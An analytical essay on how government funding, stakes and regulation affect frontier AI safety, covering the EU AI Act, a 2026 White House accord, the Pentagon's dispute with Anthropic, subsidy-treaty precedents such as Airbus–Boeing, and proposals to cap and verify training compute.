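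Regulatory scrutiny is more clearly linked to safety than the owner's finances are. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors with longer reviews before licensing later had fewer reportable safety events. The pattern holds after many controls, but it is a correlation, and reactors with slower reviews may have differed in other ways. Some of the delay was political, since licenses took about 9% longer for each typical increase in state governments' involvement. Even so, regulators examined the plants during these reviews, whereas an AI developer that slows down because it cannot raise money undergoes no such examination.

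## Whether governments use their money to demand safety

A government that pays for risky work can insist on inspecting it, and can stop it for being dangerous even when it is going well. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The research was producing results, so an investor would have had little reason to stop it, but officials feared an accident. They resumed funding in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals.

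The pause had force because public money paid for much of this research, though it did not bind scientists with private or foreign funding. If governments attached similar conditions to their support for AI, losing market discipline might not matter much, because those conditions would be a better brake. So far governments have mostly asked for things other than safety.

### What governments ask for in return

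Security conditions keep chips and models away from rivals and thieves. Commercial conditions bring jobs, investment or orders for domestic equipment. Safety conditions would make developers test their models, report incidents or limit training. A single law can combine these types. The US tax law of 2025, for example, has both strict limits on foreign influence in the AI supply chain and rules favoring domestic suppliers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

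| Support | Condition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| US tax law of 2025 | Limits on ties to "prohibited foreign entities" | Security |
| US tax law of 2025 | More domestic sourcing | Commercial |
| US shares in Intel | If Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, the government may buy another 5% | Commercial |
| US export licenses for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements | Security |
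| American chips for the UAE | Cut AI ties with China | Security |
| American chips for the UAE | Invest in US data centers | Commercial |
| US permitting law | Large data centers pay for their power and grid upgrades | Commercial |
| Cheap power in Chinese provinces | Use Chinese chips | Commercial |
| Approval for data centers in western China | Show power contracts and a plausible rate of use | Commercial |
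| Humain's planned fund | Do computing or hire people in Saudi Arabia | Commercial |
| EU gigafactories | Lead partner under EU control | Security |
| EU gigafactories | Enough turnover and experience | Commercial |
| EU gigafactories | Technology that follows EU standards on safety, security and ethics | Safety |

Eight of these thirteen conditions are commercial, four concern security and one concerns safety. The safety condition adds little to existing EU law. None requires a developer to submit a model to outside testing, report an accident or limit the size of a training run. The list is a selection, and some contracts may contain unpublished clauses.

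Security conditions make it harder to steal a dangerous model, which matters because its developer could not restrict or withdraw a stolen copy. But guarding a data center well does not make it harder to train an uncontrollable model there.

The imbalance is not surprising, because governments support AI to get it sooner or to have it at home. A condition that slowed it down would work against those aims.

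### Safety rules with no money attached

Most safety requirements are in general laws, which apply whether or not a developer takes public money. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and assess and reduce any risks to society as a whole. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

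Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion, or ten days of the company's operating losses. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a more serious threat. But no developer needs permission to train a model, and one that an American company used only inside its own laboratory would largely fall outside the law. That gap matters more as developers use their newest models for their own research.

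China does require approval before release, though its tests mainly concern content. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard, they should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The first risks listed are threats to "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, privacy and trade secrets.

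The Chinese internet company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, after the government approved it. The state therefore delayed the product for months, which Baidu's investors did not want. However, the approval rules exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do not limit training.

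The United States once had a rule that applied earlier in the process. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 now makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI spends every six minutes.

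### The White House accord

Federal policy now relies on voluntary steps. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks (Skadden, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Under the version of the framework that officials discussed with four developers in August, companies can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

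On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls on their models, independent outside auditors to check whether the controls work, and board committees to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

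The accord contained no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- By December 31, form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

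The auditors have no deadline. The companies choose their own auditors, and the published commitments do not require them to stop training if an auditor finds a serious fault.

Trump signed the permitting law the day the task force met. The law's main condition for data centers concerns the price of electricity. Congress could instead have reserved faster permits for data centers whose tenants accept an independent audit.

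Supporters see the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called it "a start", and according to its text, the steps might later become law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. The companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to.

The companies' own record was mixed that week. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without a government order. But Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security for months before the hack of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face that set off the latest alarm. Basu warns that if self-regulation fails, Washington will step in only after the damage. The accord may prove most useful as groundwork, because a government can much more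 easily require audits in its contracts once auditors exist and know what to check.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government used its leverage over a developer to try to remove the developer's safety limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept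 these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same law to make developers report their safety tests.

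Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told all military contractors to stop doing business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had applied that designation to an American company (Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026)).

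The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the department to call for authorization in real time whenever it needed an exception to the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. According to the legal site Lawfare, the government feared that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

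Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Its limits on these uses existed only in the contract. It could not see how the military used Claude, or alter a model or shut it down after delivery. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not suit it.

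The courts disagreed. In August the California judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She pointed out that Michael had told the company "we are very close here" a day after the designation. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different law, two to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery but does train each replacement.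 In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins & Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The Pentagon's money gave it little power over Anthropic, because the full value of the agreement was about what the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's order banning military contractors from doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also do business with the military, so enforcing the order literally would have cut the company off from its data centers. A government can therefore stop a frontier developer in days, which investors could do only slowly.

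In this case, officials used that power to punish Anthropic for limiting how the military used Claude. The dispute wasn't about how fast Anthropic trained Claude's successors, so it is weak evidence of how the same officials would treat a developer that slowed down. It still gives other developers a reason to think that a government customer will punish restraint.

### Soft nationalization

Some AI governance researchers call this gradual pressure *soft nationalization*. They predicted in 2024 that as AI became more important to national security, the US government would gain control of frontier developers piece by piece through separate powers, rather than take them into public ownership. Their list of possible measures ranges from reporting duties, through resident inspectors and seats on company boards, to requiring government approval for large training runs or banning them.

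Events have largely followed the prediction. Since 2024 the government has discussed taking a stake in OpenAI, threatened to compel Anthropic, restricted whom data centers can serve and begun testing models before release. But it has not required approval for large training runs, which would be the closest measure to a safety brake. The same researchers doubted that the government would slow AI at all without an agreement that included China.

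The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, who used to work at a frontier developer, thinks forceful control would defeat itself. The essay imagines the following sequence:

1. The government compels a developer to retrain its model so that it no longer refuses military tasks.
2. Senior researchers resign, and work slows.
3. Investors start to worry about political risk, and the developer struggles to pay for compute it has already ordered.
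4. The government guarantees the developer's debts. In return it demands seats on the board, regular reports and more classified work.
5. Security clearances and paperwork slow the developer further, and its rivals overtake it.

If the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier, its control would slow only that company, while the most advanced work moved to competitors. This is a reason to apply safety conditions to every developer at once.

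Anthropic's experience only partly matches the essay's scenario. Nine months after the ban, it held the largest initial public offering in history, so political risk did not keep investors away. But the government never forced the company to retrain Claude, the step that sets off the resignations in the essay.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when its own rules reduce the developer's value. Suppose it held a 5% stake in OpenAI worth $42 billion, and a new safety rule delayed a major model and cut the company's valuation by 10%. The stake would lose $4.2 billion, more than three times the largest fine the EU could impose on OpenAI at its current revenue. Officials responsible for the budget would have a reason to oppose the rule.

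The US government has faced this problem before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil wells and also oversaw their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the government split up that agency too.

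Defenders of public ownership reply that shareholders can get information and votes that regulators lack. A director can read a safety evaluation before a model's release, ask why a test took days instead of months, and vote against the release. Special rights can go further. In 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel, and this share lets the president veto plans such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let a government veto its largest training runs.

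Governments seldom ask for such rights to improve safety. The veto at US Steel protects jobs and domestic production. The US government's stake in Intel and the Chinese government's stake in DeepSeek give them little voting power. If a government wanted its shares to improve safety, it would first need to secure votes and information, and then give both to people who are not responsible for the value of the stake.

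Selling the shares would not remove the conflict completely, because the Treasury would still have a claim on 21% of every profitable American company's taxable income. Basu also argues that Trump and the AI industry have tied their fortunes together so closely that neither could disown a failure, and they did so without the government owning a stake in any AI developer.

### When public money would make a better brake

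A government that funds AI computing would need someone outside the developer to judge the danger. METR's review of Anthropic shows the limits of voluntary arrangements, because Anthropic supplied the evidence and could have vetoed the result. The government could hire the evaluators itself and make full access a condition of support.

The government would also need to write down in advance what would make it stop funding a project, such as a model becoming able to automate most AI research before its developer has tested safeguards. Halfway through the state bank's poor project in the soft-budget example, finishing still looked $2 billion better than stopping, so an official deciding then would probably continue. Stopping is the better choice if the finished model would do more than $2 billion of expected harm to other people, but the bank's accounts don't include that harm. A rule that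 automatically stops payment after a failed evaluation would take the decision away from an official who wants to finish the project. Congress could make the rule harder to waive by requiring a vote to do so.

Finally, funding conditions work only if the developer needs the next payment. Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth a day's revenue, just as a virologist with private funding could ignore the 2014 pause in federal funding. Export licenses and grid connections give a government more leverage over a rich developer than cash does, because private investors cannot supply them.

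Government money would carry the most leverage in a rescue. Congress could attach tough conditions to Chrysler's rescue in 1979 because the company had no other source of funding. A frontier developer that private lenders had abandoned would be in just as weak a position, and would probably have to accept outside evaluators, a stopping rule and payment in stages. A rescue would therefore do the most to remove market discipline, but it would also give a government its best chance to impose a safety brake of its own. Judging by the conditions governments have set so far, they would be more likely to ask for jobs and domestic chips.

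## What state backing does to the chances of agreement

A government that attaches strict safety conditions to its funding slows its own developers while foreign ones carry on. The government would risk less if rival governments accepted the same limits. Paying for compute could make such an agreement easier, because the government could withdraw the money. It could also make agreement harder, because the government would have its own money and reputation at stake.

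### Governments as bargaining partners

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, so OpenAI and Google could end up in court if they agreed to train smaller models. Governments can sign such an agreement, and if they also pay for the compute, they can carry it out by cutting a budget.

Agreement between governments has worked with warships. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships. Each navy was its country's only buyer of battleships, so an agreement among five governments stopped most construction. The limits held for about 14 years, although the navies went on competing in cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. Japan's quota was 60% of Britain's and America's, which many Japanese officers found humiliating, and Japan left the treaty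 at the end of 1936.

No government is in that position with AI. If the US government canceled every loan and tax break, the hyperscalers would still have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. In China, too, private companies train the best models. Either government would need a law to limit training, just as if it had never spent anything.

Large data centers are at least easy to find, since satellites can photograph them and they need huge power connections. Their purpose is harder to establish, because a data center that runs existing models for customers looks the same from above as one that trains a new model. A similar problem arose in 1983, when the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and accused the Soviet Union of breaking a 1972 treaty on missile defense. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted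 the violation only in 1989.

State backing also gives officials reasons to refuse a treaty limit. A half-finished public data center would lose much of its value if the treaty banned the work it was designed for, and a minister who had announced it as a national achievement would have to explain the loss. If the military relies on the same chips, officials will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in.

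Commercial losses can slow AI development in two rival countries without a treaty. If AI stopped attracting investors, companies in both countries would cut back at about the same time, and neither government would have to trust the other. If one government covered the losses, the other country's companies would see their rivals still building and ask for the same help. Governments have spent decades trying to end such subsidy contests in trade.

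### The OECD's limits on state lending

Many governments lend to foreign buyers, or guarantee their loans, so that they will buy the country's exports. In the 1970s governments competed by offering ever cheaper credit, at growing cost to their own taxpayers. In 1978 a group of them agreed on limits through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Their Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits has four main rules:

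- The buyer normally pays at least 15% of the price up front.
- A fixed-rate state loan must charge at least a set minimum, generally one percentage point above the yield on government bonds.
- The lender must charge a minimum fee for the risk of default.
- The buyer must repay within a maximum period, which is 15 years for most projects since a reform in 2023.

Suppose a foreign buyer orders $100 million of turbines. The exporter's government can finance at most $85 million, and if its bonds pay 5%, it must charge at least 6%. Without the minimum rate, it might lend at 3%, which would cost taxpayers about $1.7 million in the first year because the government borrows at 5%.

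The Arrangement is not legally binding, but a government that wants to offer better terms has to tell the others, which may then match them. Breaking the rules therefore costs money and wins few orders. The limits are also easy to check, because anyone who knows a loan's interest rate and repayment date can see whether it complies.

In October 2021 the members went further and stopped supporting exports for new coal-fired power plants without carbon capture. The ban is the closest precedent for a safety brake, because it cut off state money for a technology over its harm to outsiders. But it did not bind private banks, and coal plants already had cleaner competitors.

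The Arrangement's main weakness is that China has never joined. Separate talks that included China began in 2012 and stopped in 2020 without an agreement. In 2019 Congress told the US Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, to reserve part of its lending for competing with China in fields that include AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to use its financing tools, including this bank, to promote exports of American AI systems. The Arrangement limits the terms of such loans but lets its members match a Chinese offer that exceeds those limits.

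### How the WTO defines and punishes subsidies

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules cover far more kinds of support, and China is a member. The WTO's subsidy agreement, which took effect in 1995, defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that gives the recipient a benefit it could not get on the market. The rules apply only to support for particular companies, industries or regions, so they cover a discount for chip factories but not a tax cut for every business.

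| Kind of subsidy | Test | What a government that objects can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Depends on exporting, or on using domestic goods | Demand its immediate withdrawal |
| Actionable | Harms another member's industry or sales | Prove the harm and demand that the other government remove it |

If the subsidizing government does not comply, the WTO can authorize the other government to retaliate with tariffs. For actionable subsidies, the tariffs must be proportional to the harm. A government can also impose a duty on subsidized imports after its own investigation, without going to the WTO first.

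By this definition, the Chinese provinces that cut power bills for data centers using Chinese chips appear to be giving a prohibited subsidy. But a successful complaint would protect foreign chipmakers and do nothing to reduce training. The agreement covers goods, but renting compute and selling access to a model are services, and the WTO has never agreed on subsidy rules for services. The agreement also measures harm to competitors, so a subsidy that sped up dangerous AI without reducing another country's sales would break no rule.

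Punishment also works badly for AI because a government that loses a WTO subsidy case only has to remove the subsidy or its effects from then on, and usually owes nothing for the past. An AI developer that trained a model with illegal aid would keep the model. Governments can also claim a national security exception. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges it needs to hear cases, so a losing government can block most rulings by appealing.

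### Why Airbus and Boeing took 17 years

European governments had supported Airbus, a consortium of French, German, British and Spanish manufacturers, since 1970. GAO's *International Trade* (1994), a review by Congress's audit agency, cites an estimate that they had committed $13.1 billion to it, or $25.8 billion after counting what the money could have earned elsewhere. In response, a study for the EU put US government support for American manufacturers between 1976 and 1990 at $18 billion to $22 billion, provided through military and space research and the tax system.

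The two sides agreed on limits in 1992. According to Airbus, the agreement capped American research support at 3% of the US civil aircraft industry's turnover.

| Term of the 1992 agreement | Dispute over measurement | Result by 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| State loans for at most 33% of the cost of developing an aircraft | Little, though the US could not see the terms of older loans | A large cut from an estimated 75% |
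| No support for production | Whether the ban covered general aid or only aid for one aircraft | The US had seen no new general aid |
| A cap on benefits from government research | No agreed method | The EU thought the US might have exceeded it; the US reported no benefits at all |

American manufacturers had revenues of $25.4 billion from commercial aircraft in 1993, so the 3% cap would have allowed about $760 million a year in support. The EU's study implies that support averaged $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion a year before the agreement. The Americans would have had to cut their support by a third or more under the EU's method, but not at all under their own.

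The agreement also had no court or arbitrator, only consultations. GAO doubted it would last, though the chief American negotiator thought both sides had good reasons to stay in it. Europe was safe from American trade action over past aid, and Boeing faced a less heavily subsidized rival. American manufacturers had repeatedly opposed trade action in the 1980s because they feared losing sales to European airlines. By the early 2000s Airbus was delivering more aircraft than Boeing. On October 6, 2004, at Boeing's urging, the United States withdrew and complained to the WTO. The EU filed its own case the following year.

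Both sides won their cases. In October 2019 a WTO arbitrator let the United States impose countermeasures on up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year, an amount based on the harm done from 2011 to 2013, according to Scoop's *Arbitrator issues decision in Airbus subsidy dispute*. A year later the WTO allowed the EU countermeasures of almost $4 billion a year. WITA, a Washington trade association, wrote that the two cases had taken up a huge share of the WTO's capacity to handle disputes and had delayed other cases.

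For about a year, only the United States had tariffs in place. The EU added its own in November 2020, and within four months the two sides suspended both sets. In June 2021 they extended the pause to five years. Shared losses were probably one reason for the pause. President Biden, who had taken office in January, also wanted to repair relations with allies, and DW adds that both manufacturers wanted to concentrate on Comac, China's state-owned aircraft maker.

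The truce did not settle the dispute. Under the terms published by the US trade representative's office (USTR, 2021), each side "intends" to finance its manufacturer on market terms and to fund research through an open process. Trade ministers consult at least once a year. The truce replaced the 33% cap, which a government could calculate, with a standard that depends on what a private lender would have charged. William Reinsch, a former US trade official, said the two sides had "kicked the can down the road" on questions such as whether Airbus must repay past subsidies (HeraldNet, *EU US reach deal to end Airbus Boeing trade dispute*).

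The weakness showed in June 2026, when the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion ($3.4 billion) of financing for Airbus, days after the EU had backed an extension of the truce. The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* reports that Boeing asked the US government to demand a "full accounting of the terms", and that the bank called it "a normal loan, carrying interest". The loan contains a subsidy only if the bank charged less than the market rate, which outsiders can't tell without knowing the rate. If it charged one percentage point less, the subsidy is €30 million a year.

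In late October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his office still had no details and that the loan risked violating the truce. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the wider trade agreement between the US and the EU could unravel too. The EU replied that it remained "fully committed" to the 2021 deal, according to *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (Naharnet, 2026). A dispute about airliners can also become a security question, and President Trump had by then ordered up to 180 days of talks on aircraft imports on national security grounds (*Adjusting Imports of Commercial Aircraft, Jet Engines*, White House, 2026).

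### What an AI agreement would have to copy

Limits on state support held best where governments could measure the support, where only a few governments had to agree, and where each lost money without the limits. The OECD's rules meet all three conditions. The 1992 aircraft agreement had few parties, but they never agreed on how to measure research support, and the agreement collapsed once one side expected to gain more from a lawsuit.

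Negotiating an agreement to cut AI subsidies would be like the aircraft dispute, but harder to resolve. Washington would point to China's cheap land and electricity, and Beijing would point to American tax write-offs, military contracts and the government's shares in Intel. Neither government publishes enough for the other to calculate its total subsidies.

Even a perfect subsidy agreement would not limit training. Airbus and Boeing were free to build as many aircraft as private money would pay for, and AI developers would be just as free to train models with private money. The agreement would at most bring back market discipline, which would hardly constrain Google.

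Compute is easier to measure than subsidies. A government can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run uses, much as an export credit agency can read an interest rate. The precedents therefore support limiting compute directly. They also show the danger of leaving enforcement to litigation, since the United States waited 15 years for permission to retaliate, and AI models improve too quickly for such a delay.

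### The diplomacy of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, the first visit by an American president in nine years. The two governments adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" to describe their relationship. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, includes the view that both sides were becoming less interested in separating their economies. Huld, in *The Xi-Trump Summit*, found few tangible results, mainly more farm trade and new bodies to discuss trade and investment. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the meeting had made discussion of the subject more practical.

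AI became a formal subject between China and the United States in September, when officials discussed it during trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with another round in November. They would also set up a communication channel (Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026, quoting Reuters). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of mid-November, neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

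A warning channel is much easier to agree on than a limit, because neither side has to give anything up. It could still help later, since a government that learns of a serious accident abroad has a stronger reason to negotiate. The United States has also put forward its Treasury secretary, whose department deals with taxes and trade finance, so the right officials would already be involved if the talks turned to money. The November chip rule, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent compute abroad, has given Beijing something to ask for in return.

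On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas but not to let foreigners use them through a website or app. Open-source models that are already public would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft gives Beijing better records of where its technology goes, which could help with verification, but it treats AI as a national asset to guard.

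Britain made the most ambitious proposal. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what the compact should guarantee: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check them, and the technology serves the public good.

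| Initiative | What it covers | Any limit on spending, subsidies or training compute |
|---|---|---|
| May summit | General relations, farm trade, new trade and investment bodies | None announced |
| US–China AI dialogue | Risks and benefits, warnings about incidents | None announced |
| China's draft export controls | Technology leaving China | None; the draft restricts exports only |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, disclosure, outside checks, public benefit | None |

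The G20 is a good place to discuss state funding for AI computing. Its members include the United States, China, the EU, Saudi Arabia and Japan, whose state lenders are paying for the power plant at OpenAI's Ohio campus. The UAE is the only large public backer in this account that isn't a member. But the group has a poor record on subsidies. In 2009 its leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term, but let each government decide which of its own subsidies were inefficient. Several reported that they had none. The International Energy Agency estimated that subsidies for using fossil fuels passed $1 trillion in 2022.

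### Proposals to cap and verify compute

Researchers have written much more specific proposals than governments have. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check a limit on large training runs:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps records of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the records and that the recorded runs were legal.
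4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors can check a small sample of a country's listed chips and still be likely to catch a forbidden run. If a developer used 1% of the listed chips for the run, checking 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip that was used, but this method would not detect a run that used only unlisted chips.

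State ownership makes data centers easier to inspect but the list of chips less reliable. A government can order its own telecom company to open a data center, whereas a private owner may go to court. But a government that wanted to cheat could leave its own chips off the list. Private ownership creates records that a state cannot easily rewrite, because neoclouds borrow against their chips and the lenders want to know where the chips are. Employees of private companies can also resign and talk to the press, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

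MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Once expanded, a large EU gigafactory could reach the cap in about nine hours.

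State ownership would make it easier to gather chips into monitored sites, and a government would not have to compensate itself for their lost value. American companies would demand compensation for a ban that made much of their investment worthless, or lobby against it. But governments that had just paid for large data centers would be harder to persuade to accept the same ban, and every public program for large training clusters adds a government that would lose from it.

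Verification also needs technology, much of which still has to be developed and tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Private investors have little reason to pay for developing verification technology, so this is one kind of government AI spending that would make an agreement more likely.

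### Countries that buy chips but train no frontier models

Many governments that subsidize compute have no frontier developer. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and companies would receive more than 260,000 of its chips. Once expanded, the EU's gigafactories would add at least the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, and the Gulf states want hundreds of thousands of newer chips. While chips are scarce, these orders may slow frontier scaling slightly by leaving fewer for OpenAI or Google. They would not have this effect if the owners rented the chips to a frontier developer, as Abu Dhabi plans to.

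These countries complicate an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because a developer facing a limit at home could train there. They would have to join too, and the aircraft talks suggest which terms they might accept. In the early 1990s the United States and the EU tried to extend their subsidy limits to other countries with aerospace industries. Japan and Canada rejected limits based on support, and GAO concluded that other countries did not think such an agreement served their interests. Countries trying to catch up have the most to lose from a ban on subsidies.

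These countries would give up much less under a cap on the largest training runs if governments set it near the current frontier. South Korea could keep subsidizing its data centers and would lose only runs that it could not afford anyway. A cap as low as MIRI's would be much harder for it to accept.

Some of these countries also control parts of the chip supply that everyone else needs. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. Records from those factories could track the chips that Europe, the Gulf and the United States buy. They would not cover the chips that China makes for itself, and a main purpose of Beijing's subsidies is to increase their number.
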